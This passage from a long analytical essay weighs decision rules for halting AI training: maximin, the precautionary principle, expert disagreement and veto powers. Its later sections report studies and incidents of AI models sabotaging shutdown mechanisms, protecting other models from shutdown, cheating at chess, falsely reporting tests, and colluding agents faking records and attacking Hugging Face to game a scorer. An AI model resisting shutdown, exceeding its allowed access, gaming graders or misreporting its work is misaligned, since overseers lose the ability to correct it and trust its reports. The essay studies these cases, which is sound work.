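One rule for such cases, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can lead to absurd choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, even if the 15 were 99% likely.

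The rule also has a strange result for the training run. The worst result of waiting for the test is −3, and the worst result of stopping for good is 0, so a developer following maximin would refuse even a perfect test if waiting for it could lead to a small loss. Under another rule, minimax regret, the developer minimises the largest possible gap between the result it gets and the best result it could have had. Stopping for good could leave it 10 short, going on 190 short, and waiting only 3 short, so it would wait.

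The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a restricted version of maximin in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, he would choose by the worst outcome only when four conditions hold:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
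- The options they reject have outcomes they cannot accept.
- The threats they consider are realistic.

Gardiner compares this to buying insurance, where people pay a small premium to avoid ruin. A one-day halt over a credible threat of catastrophe looks much like a premium, but an indefinite halt doesn't, because it would mean giving up things many people care a great deal about, such as new medicines. The second condition therefore fails for most long halts unless the feared outcome is so bad that no gain could make up for it.

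Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy. If a precaution has almost no downside and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every rule recommends it. The example therefore gives little guidance about harder cases, such as a halt at one AI developer when rivals may go on to cause the same catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that any single rule captures people's intuitions about precaution. It argues that a handful of different practices from navigation capture them better.

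Philosophers also disagree about why anyone should focus on the worst case. People may dislike unknown probabilities, or they may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the second attitude justifies this focus better. Once someone estimates the danger, a manager who was cautious only because the odds were unknown could relax, while one who gives extra weight to catastrophe would remain cautious. The paper also allows for views that give the worst case more weight without ignoring everything else. Such views would let a developer pay 3 for the test.

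### Precaution against precaution

Many treaties contain a looser idea called the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions before science has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

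Critics say the precautionary principle is either obvious or contradictory. Few sensible people demand certainty before taking precautions, so the weaker wording adds little. The stronger wording seems to contradict itself, because precautions have dangers too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they tend to focus on one threat at a time.

This objection is a strong one against halting AI work, since a halt could help a careless rival or delay a cure. If a plausible threat of serious harm is enough to forbid an activity, then both the training run and the halt are forbidden, and the developer has no permitted option. Someone who cites the precautionary principle only against the run is ignoring the dangers of halting.

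Neil Manson made a different objection in 2002. If the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a precaution, it can justify almost any choice, including rejecting the precaution, because nobody can rule out that the precaution itself will lead to catastrophe. For all anyone knows, God severely punishes people who choose their beliefs to avoid future harm. Likewise, a halted AI model might have stopped the next plague if work on it had continued. Every side of a dispute can cite possibilities like these, so they cannot settle it.

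The usual reply to Manson is to require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies. One strong version, quoted in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), covers only activities that could lead to catastrophe through a "scientifically plausible mechanism". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik wants reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. He judges plausibility on scientific grounds, such as whether a threat has precedents or fits what is known. A threat can be plausible in this sense even if people think it very unlikely.

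The hypothetical reviewer would pass such a test because she can describe how a grader that rewards false reports might teach a model to deceive people, and Anthropic has linked flawed training environments to misaligned behaviour. A colleague whose only basis for concern was a dream that the model would turn against its developers would fail the test.

Requiring a minimum of evidence does not answer Sunstein's objection, however. Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for the precaution's own dangers also meets the minimum. If the precaution is stopping AI work, the evidence for danger from a careless rival may well meet it.

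Steel's own answer is proportionality. He thinks a usable version of the precautionary principle has to specify the harm, how much is known about it, and the precaution to take. A review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains that proportionality places two limits on how these can be combined. Consistency requires that the version used to justify a precaution not also forbid it. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly of the precautions that meet this requirement.

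Suppose a developer's rule is to avoid any action with a plausible path to catastrophe. The rule could recommend a three-day halt to the reviewer's run without contradicting itself, because three days are very unlikely to give a rival a decisive lead. A three-year halt could give a rival that lead, so the rule might forbid it too. The developer could then require stronger evidence before treating a path to catastrophe as plausible. The rule could consistently recommend the long halt if the evidence of deception met this higher standard and the evidence about rivals did not. Suspending only the tasks with the faulty grader would be more efficient if it gave the same protection.

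Proportionality removes the contradiction and leads to something close to the fourth view, in which longer halts need stronger evidence. But the developer still chooses which harm to consider and how much evidence to require. It could require just enough to exclude its employee's worry, which is another reason to set limits in advance.

### Uncertainty as a reason for a general halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, favour an eventual worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) would keep the halt in place until the field had "justified confidence" that work could resume without catastrophic risk. They think this might take decades.

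They would first build what they call an off switch, meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop AI development on demand. The case for this rests on option value and is easier to accept than the case for a halt, because a government that thinks a halt unnecessary today may still want to be able to order one.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use uncertainty to argue for strict limits on training. Their draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they prefer low limits because setting them too high could have enormous consequences.

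The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the treaty's upper limit, so the treaty would ban new runs on a scale that developers have already used without catastrophe. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. A scale that was safe in 2025 might therefore not be safe later.

Scher and colleagues also argue from an estimate of the risk. They say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that other industries, such as nuclear power, guard against far less likely and far smaller disasters. Anyone who accepts that figure does not need maximin, because an expected-value calculation would justify a very expensive halt if it removed most of the danger. Scher and colleagues admit that their halt would give up useful AI abilities and the United States'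 lead, impose losses on industry, and create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they consider the race to superintelligence worse.

Barrett and colleagues examined the closely related argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They suspect that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to it. The argument also requires that a treaty be the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments adopt it now, and they find that the book argues much less fully for these two steps. The book also omits new training methods that might produce safer systems. These gaps weaken the case for an immediate treaty more than the case for fearing superintelligence.

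A long halt, like a short one, makes sense only if something done during it could change the decision. Barnett and Scher expect decades of research to produce a more mature field. But if researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by studying advanced AI, they might still lack the confidence to restart after those decades.

Barrett and colleagues add that both choices are partly reversible. A country that signs a treaty could withdraw from it, and one that refuses could sign later. Critics of an immediate halt can therefore argue that waiting has option value, since governments may learn that the danger is smaller than they feared. Scher and colleagues reply that the chance to halt may disappear. AI chips may spread too widely to monitor, or AI systems may start to improve themselves too quickly, and extinction would rule out signing later. Option value is a reason to preserve whichever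 choice would otherwise be lost first, but with an unprecedented technology there is little experience to show which one that is.

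## Disagreement among experts as a reason to pause

When people have little experience of a hazard they usually turn to experts, but experts on AI differ enormously about the danger. Some people treat that disagreement as a reason to stop in itself. Their argument runs as follows:

- Continuing is acceptable only if the people responsible can be confident that the chance of grave harm is low.
- Competent people with the same evidence differ widely about that chance, and some of them think it is high.
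- A person who disagrees with people as competent as herself, and has no separate reason to think they are mistaken, cannot stay confident that she is right.
- So nobody is entitled to the confidence that continuing requires, and the work should pause.

Requiring confidence that the work is safe puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Without that requirement, expert disagreement would not show whether to pause, because it undermines confidence that the work is dangerous just as much as confidence that it is safe. Someone who thinks work may continue until there is evidence of danger can therefore reject the argument without disputing any claim about the experts.

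### When equals disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally accurate in the past, but this time one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

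The philosopher Adam Elga defends this "equal weight view" in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Suppose two equally good judges of horse races disagree about who won, and one of them stays 70% sure that she is right. Elga argues that if she did this after every disagreement, she would eventually reach the absurd conclusion that she was the better judge, having learned only that they disagreed.

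Suppose the hypothetical reviewer puts the chance of a real hazard at 5% and her colleague puts it at 1%. If they treat each other as peers and average their estimates, both arrive at 3%. That is above the 2% threshold for a two-week halt, so the colleague should now support one. But if they had started at 3% and 0.5%, the average would have been 1.75%, which is below the threshold, and the reviewer would have had to stop supporting a halt.

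In another of Christensen's examples, two doctors study the same patient. One is 65% confident in a theory that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 65% confident in a rival theory that calls for a different one. Christensen thinks the first doctor cannot insist on the painful treatment while admitting that his colleague's opinion is just as well supported. If they split the difference, both give each theory a 50% chance, and the pain becomes a good reason to choose the other treatment. Disagreement about an AI hazard likewise changes the probability, and the choice then depends on the downsides of each option. It therefore favours a pause with minor downsides much more than one with major downsides.

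Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. In one of his examples, the evidence supports only 30% confidence in a claim, but two peers misread it as supporting 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, they should split the difference, and 80% is then the reasonable confidence for them to have. Kelly thinks the original evidence must still count, alongside the fact that a competent person read it differently. He had earlier argued that a peer's belief adds nothing, because counting both the belief and the evidence behind it counts the same thing twice. The usual reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a forensic expert's reading of the evidence does seem to add something to it.

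Weatherson (2013) also points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that many competent philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who holds it has to become less confident in it.

Elga himself limits the scope of the view. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these, so she has no independent basis for counting Beth as a peer. Disputes about whether advanced AI will destroy humanity often involve similar clusters of related disagreements. The two diners also had a long record of restaurant bills to compare, while nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. The argument from disagreement is therefore strongest when two engineers disagree after reading the same transcripts, and much weaker in the large disputes where people most often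 use it.

### How far AI experts differ

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of the researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that question, and their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave far higher figures.

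The wording of a question can greatly change experts' answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when the same survey asked about the "full automation of labor" instead of machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, the median date moved by more than 69 years. The extinction figures seem less sensitive to wording. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, respondents were given four versions of the extinction question, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

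A team at University College London instead used an open question, asking more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from their answers that existential danger is not a prominent concern. Both results could be right, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still name something else as her main worry.

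The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has also found wide disagreement among experts. In its 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave only 30%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested whether discussion closes such gaps. According to its report, it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The worried group, all specialists in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly generalists with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%.

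Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. The two groups were much closer on the chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. So they seem to have disagreed less about whether AI is dangerous than about how soon and how suddenly the harm could come, and a few weeks of discussion could not settle that. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, presents the project as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration.

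All these figures concern AI in general. A 5% chance of catastrophe from future AI is relevant to a worldwide halt, but it is little help in deciding whether to stop a particular training run now.

### Three ways to combine ten opinions

A developer that consults several experts needs a rule for combining their answers into one probability. Suppose it asks ten experts how likely a run is to be dangerous, and eight say 0.1% while two say 20%. The mean is about 4.1% and the median is 0.1%.

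A third method uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 20% means 1 to 4. The geometric mean of the ten odds is

(1/999)^0.8 × (1/4)^0.2 ≈ 0.003

which is a probability of about 0.3%. Against a 2% threshold, only the mean calls for a halt. The next table shows how the answers change with the number of worried experts.

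| Experts out of ten who say 20% | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 12% | 20% | 2.7% |

If the developer combines the ten experts' estimates by taking the mean, one worried expert is enough to stop the run. It takes five with the median and six with the geometric mean of odds. The developer could therefore decide whether the run stops by choosing the rule, before any of the experts had looked at a transcript.

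The mean makes sense if the developer cannot tell which experts are right. If there is an 80% chance that the true figure is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 20%, the overall chance of a hazard is 4.1%, which is the number to use in the threshold formula. However, a single alarmist or liar can move the mean a long way.

Outliers have little effect on the median, but it also doesn't reflect how worried the minority is. If the two experts had said 99% because they had found proof of sabotage in the logs, the median would still be 0.1%.

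The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after the developer combines their answers. If a test result is twice as likely when the hazard is real, every expert doubles her odds, and the combined odds double in either order. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities depends on the order, giving about 6.8% if the experts update first and 7.8% if the developer combines their answers first. But a single very low estimate can greatly reduce the geometric mean. If one of the eight calm experts said one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the result would fall from 0.3% to less than 0.1%, and if she said zero, it would fall to zero.

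The mean seems the best of the three for a short halt, because missing a grave hazard is much worse than losing a day. The developer should spend that day finding out why the two experts disagree with the other eight. The two may have noticed something the others missed, which would matter more than any way of averaging. A rule that lets one person in ten decide is much harder to defend for a long halt.

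### Objections to stopping because experts disagree

Experts also disagree about the effects of halting. Lifland thinks an American pause could lead other countries to pause too, while Amodei expects authoritarian states to continue developing AI. If disagreement about a grave danger means no one is entitled to be confident that continuing is safe, then no one is entitled to be confident that a long halt is safe either. The argument would then rule out both, as the precautionary principle can.

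Disagreement may also never end. The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had time, goodwill and skilled organisers, and they still disagreed widely at the end. A pause that lasts until such people agree could be permanent, so a pause based on disagreement, like any other, needs a planned test.

People can manufacture disagreement. A rival has a reason to pay for doubters if a lack of consensus is enough to stop the work, while a rule that stops work only when experts agree it is dangerous gives the developer a reason to pay for reassurance, as the paper industry did when it funded a new reading of the dioxin slides. A developer can limit both kinds of influence by choosing the panel and the rule for combining its opinions before a dispute begins, and by requiring experts to give reasons that others can check and to disclose who pays them.

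An expert panel's conclusions depend on who is on it, even when every member is honest. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. This difference may arise because company staff know more about the newest systems, or because people who expect great things of AI are more likely to work at AI companies.

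Selection by outlook can have an even larger effect. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5% before anyone had spoken, about three times the researchers' mean. The question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most to begin with.

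The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. This survey comes closer than the others to addressing whether work should stop, because respondents compared the risk with the most they would accept. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, supported the survey. Its support is a reason to look closely at how the organisers chose the respondents and worded the questions, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

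### Consensus as a condition for going on

The same institute is behind the best-known proposal to make expert agreement a formal condition. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' polling found that 64% of people agreed and 5% supported the status quo.

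A consensus condition has a clear advantage over a safety case because a developer cannot declare a scientific consensus by itself, whereas it writes its own safety case and often judges it as well. If a mistake could kill people everywhere, it seems reasonable that the developer should have to convince people outside the company. Requiring public support serves a different purpose, which is to obtain consent. The public might accept a risk that scientists consider high, or refuse one that scientists consider low.

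However, the Statement does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, which fields they should come from, or how small a risk counts as safe. On the panel of ten, eight experts think the danger is tiny. The work may go on if the rule requires 75% agreement, but the other two experts can block it if the rule requires 90%.

In the 2023 survey, half of the researchers gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of at least 5%, which suggests that a consensus might be far away. If "safely" meant that nine in ten researchers put the risk below 1%, a large share of them would have to change their minds. New evidence might persuade them, as it has in other sciences, but if it did not, the condition would amount to a permanent ban.

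Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee safety either. Kelly's two peers agreed on 80% when the evidence supported 30%, and a whole field could make the same kind of mistake. The Statement covers only superintelligence, so the hypothetical reviewer can't cite it as grounds for stopping an ordinary reinforcement learning run.

### Twenty people who can each stop a run

A strict consensus rule gives every doubter a veto, as does a company policy that lets any employee halt a run. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such powers produce too many mistakes even when everyone means well. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects all of them, and each estimates its value with some random error. The person who most overestimates its value will take it, even if the others correctly think it harmful.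 Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated what the goods were worth.

The problem also arises when any one person can block something, as with the veto in the United Nations Security Council. In that case the most pessimistic person decides. If N people can each halt a safe run, and each has an independent chance p of wrongly doing so, the chance of a false halt is

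1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 people each independently have a 2% chance of erring, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. To reduce that to 5%, each person's chance of erring would have to be about 0.26%.

Whether 33% is too high depends on how long the halt lasts. With the invented costs used earlier, an hour's halt costs about $600,000, so a 33% chance of a false halt costs about $200,000 on average. For a six-month halt, that average rises to about $860 million. A company can therefore let 20 people each stop a run for an hour, but letting each of them stop it for six months would be reckless.

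Requiring a second person to agree helps a great deal. In the table below, each of the 20 people independently has a 2% chance of wrongly wanting to stop a safe run and a 20% chance of noticing a real hazard.

| Who must want the halt | Chance of halting a safe run | Chance of halting a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 33% | 99% |
| Any two people | 6% | 93% |
| A majority | Almost none | 0.06% |

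Bostrom and colleagues find that a majority vote works well in their model, where everyone makes an estimate and errors are equally likely in either direction. A majority vote fails badly here because most of the staff would not notice the hazard. They also suggest that people should adjust for being the odd one out, so an employee who is alone in wanting a halt should ask why nobody else wants one. She has a serious reason to doubt herself if 19 colleagues have studied the same transcripts and see no danger, but she can infer almost nothing from their silence if they have never opened the transcripts.

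The figures change if people's errors are not independent. Suppose all 20 rely on one monitoring tool that gives a false warning on 2% of safe runs. The chance of a false halt is then only 2%, but requiring a second signature no longer reduces it, since the second person makes the same mistake. Shared blind spots are worse, because if all 20 notice the same fifth of real hazards and miss the rest, the company catches 20% of dangerous runs instead of 99%. A developer should therefore want the people who can call a halt to have different training and sources of information, even though this means more false alarms.

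The unilateralist's curse also applies to decisions to continue AI work. Suppose five AI companies each judge independently whether a harmful step is worth taking, and the harm is as large as a typical error in their estimates. Under the model's assumptions, there is about a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. The most optimistic company would then decide for everyone, which is a reason for shared rules on continuing as well as on halting.

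*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history favours people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record is unclear. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret US government papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. However, they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if other pressures hold people back too much, the curse may bring the number of lone actions closer to the right level.

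Employees at AI companies today may well keep their worries to themselves, since a false halt could cost them a promotion. A rule that tells them to defer to their colleagues would make them even less likely to speak up. The 2% error rate assumes that people speak up whenever they are worried. Where they don't, most of the warnings suppressed by a second-signature rule could be correct, so managers should find out how often staff stay silent before adopting such a rule.

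## Model behaviour that can be read in more than one way

People can read the same transcripts and still disagree about the danger, because the same behaviour can have several causes. In the invented case, the model says it ran a set of software tests that it never ran, and there are at least six possible explanations for this.

| Explanation | How it would produce the false report | What else it predicts |
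|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | The model misleads its overseers to get something they would refuse it | False reports in many kinds of task, mostly where a check is unlikely |
| Mistaken belief about a test | The model treats the task as an exercise with no real consequences | Fewer false reports when the task is plainly real |
| Pursuit of a score | The model writes whatever it expects to earn marks | False reports wherever they pay, under any grader |
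| Imitation of text | Many reports in the training text end with "all tests passed", and the model continues the pattern | False reports even where they earn nothing |
| Unclear instructions | The task asked for a report of passed tests and did not say what to write if none had run | No false reports once the instructions cover this |
| Faulty grader | The grader gives full marks to any report of passed tests, so training reinforces them | Fewer false reports after training with a repaired grader |

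More than one of these readings can be true at once. A faulty grader can teach a model to pursue scores, and the habit may spread. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it in environments that Anthropic uses. They found that learning to cheat there can lead to serious, broader misalignment.

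### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the model simply had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how they rebuilt the test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was to ask for another problem.

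| Version of the test | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing a shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The first figure, 93%, is a strict count that treats even the model saving its answers as non-compliance, so it isn't the share of shutdowns the model sabotaged. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions.

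The fourth version is the most informative. A strong survival drive should have produced more resistance when the model faced permanent replacement, but the model showed none. The researchers concluded that the test gives little evidence of such a drive, though they did not rule out a mild one.

Palisade's later results are harder to explain by unclear wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Stricter instructions mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. The strictest wording, quoted in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, put the shutdown ahead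 of "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own version of the test, and they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. It took this as more evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. But it did not test Grok 4, so its explanation may not hold for all models.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no sabotage when prompts did not stress the importance of reaching a goal. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz then tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model. One of the researchers, Song, said their prompts contained no language stressing goals, so such language does not explain the result. Other explanations remain,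 such as imitation or a response to signs that the scenario was a test.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that "unclear instructions" and "self-preservation" are not competing explanations. The commenter argued that the model resisted shutdown because it would have been unable to finish its task, and that the same reasoning applies to almost any task. On this view, developers can forbid one harmful shortcut in the prompt, but they can't list them all. One of the researchers replied that the test is evidence only that the model avoids shutdown to finish a particular task, not that it has a general tendency to avoid shutdown.

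The reply is a fair criticism of claims about a survival drive, but it is less reassuring to developers, because a model that would disable a safety control to finish some maths problems might do the same during more important work. Google DeepMind accepts the behaviour as a legitimate concern, but classes it as a risk of accidents rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

### What ape research can teach

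In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raise similar doubts about the whole field of research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers did not intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs, and that Nim may have been signing at random until he got food or tickles.

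Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has weak theory, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. In one famous anecdote, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker online and deceived him into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.

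They also discuss a study of models playing chess against a strong program. They accept that o3 cheated, since it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. They recommend comparisons that change one thing at a time. For example, if a model wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, researchers should check whether it also wavers between two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend.

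Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible. One objection they answer is that the possible harm is so grave that researchers should count any kind of data as evidence of scheming. They reply that adjusting the evidence to suit the stakes leads to groupthink and confirmation bias. A developer can accept this and still stop work when the evidence is weak, because its threshold probability for stopping already reflects the stakes. If it also raised its estimate of the probability of scheming because of the stakes, it would count them twice.

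Another objection is that models change every few months, so a study with every possible control may arrive too late. Summerfield and colleagues partly concede this, but think the field favours speed too much. They also accept that a model able to scheme is a risk even if it has no tendency to scheme, but they consider this risk smaller because people can tell a compliant model what to do.

They criticised tests that use elaborate fictional stories to draw out bad behaviour. That criticism is somewhat weaker now, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without such a story prompting them.

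### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts from that incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' task was to break into target programs using one specified flaw. By mistake, this was impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the targets in the set. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another on an unauthorised message board, and worked together. About 700 eventually joined the attack.

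METR used an AI model to label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
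| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scoring program. This suggests that the agents were pursuing a score and acting on a mistaken belief. They had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

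Unclear instructions explain the behaviour poorly, because the task said that only the specified flaw would count, and agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their scope. A long-term plot against people also fits the evidence poorly. At least 96 transcripts contain faked records, but the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive humans, and OpenAI's researchers had the same impression. However, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so.

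Nolan reports that Redwood Research called the behaviour score-seeking misalignment. The forum post *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* agrees but argues that the same motive could lead to a loss of control in more capable models. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that score-seeking is an inference, since nobody has observed the motive directly.

METR's method makes this objection more serious. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to label the motives. It had no time to check the labels closely, and found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Summerfield and colleagues also point out that a model's written reasoning can be an incomplete guide to what produces its answers. The score-seeking explanation is probably the best available, but METR's figures make it look more certain than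 it is.

Anthropic gave a different explanation for the unauthorised actions its own model, Mythos 5, took during the UK AI Security Institute's test. According to Nolan, the company described a pattern of "motivated reasoning". The model kept its initial belief that it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet, and it was also willing to act harmfully to complete its task. Clearer signs that the setting is real should correct a simple mistake, but they may not correct a belief that persists because it allows the model to finish the task. Both companies also blamed their reinforcement learning environments, so training may have produced both kinds of behaviour.

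### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose that, before anyone read the transcripts, the chance of a serious fault in the reviewer's run was 1%. By a serious fault she means that the model is learning to deceive people in general, and the only alternative is a harmless bug in the grader. Suppose also that transcripts like hers are five times as likely under a serious fault as under a bug. The odds of a serious fault are then

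(1/99) × 5 = 5/99

which is a probability of 5/104, or about 4.8%.

With the invented costs used earlier, this probability is well above the 2% threshold for a two-week halt and just below the 5.2% threshold for a six-month one. Any ratio above about 2 would support the two-week halt, so that conclusion is fairly secure. The case against six months is fragile, because a ratio of 5.5 would reverse it and nobody can estimate such ratios that precisely.

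A transcript is evidence for a feared explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the alternatives. People often check only how well it fits the explanation they fear. If that explanation starts with a probability of 1%, and a grader bug would produce the same transcripts just as often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%, however sinister the transcripts look.

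The ratio of 5 applies to all 14 transcripts together, because a single bug could have produced them all. Multiplying by 5 for each transcript would wrongly give a ratio of about six billion and near certainty of a serious fault.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

An experiment is useful if the explanations predict different results. The engineers could rerun the tasks and instruct the model to write "not run" whenever it has not run the tests. If the false reports disappear, unclear instructions become a more likely cause.

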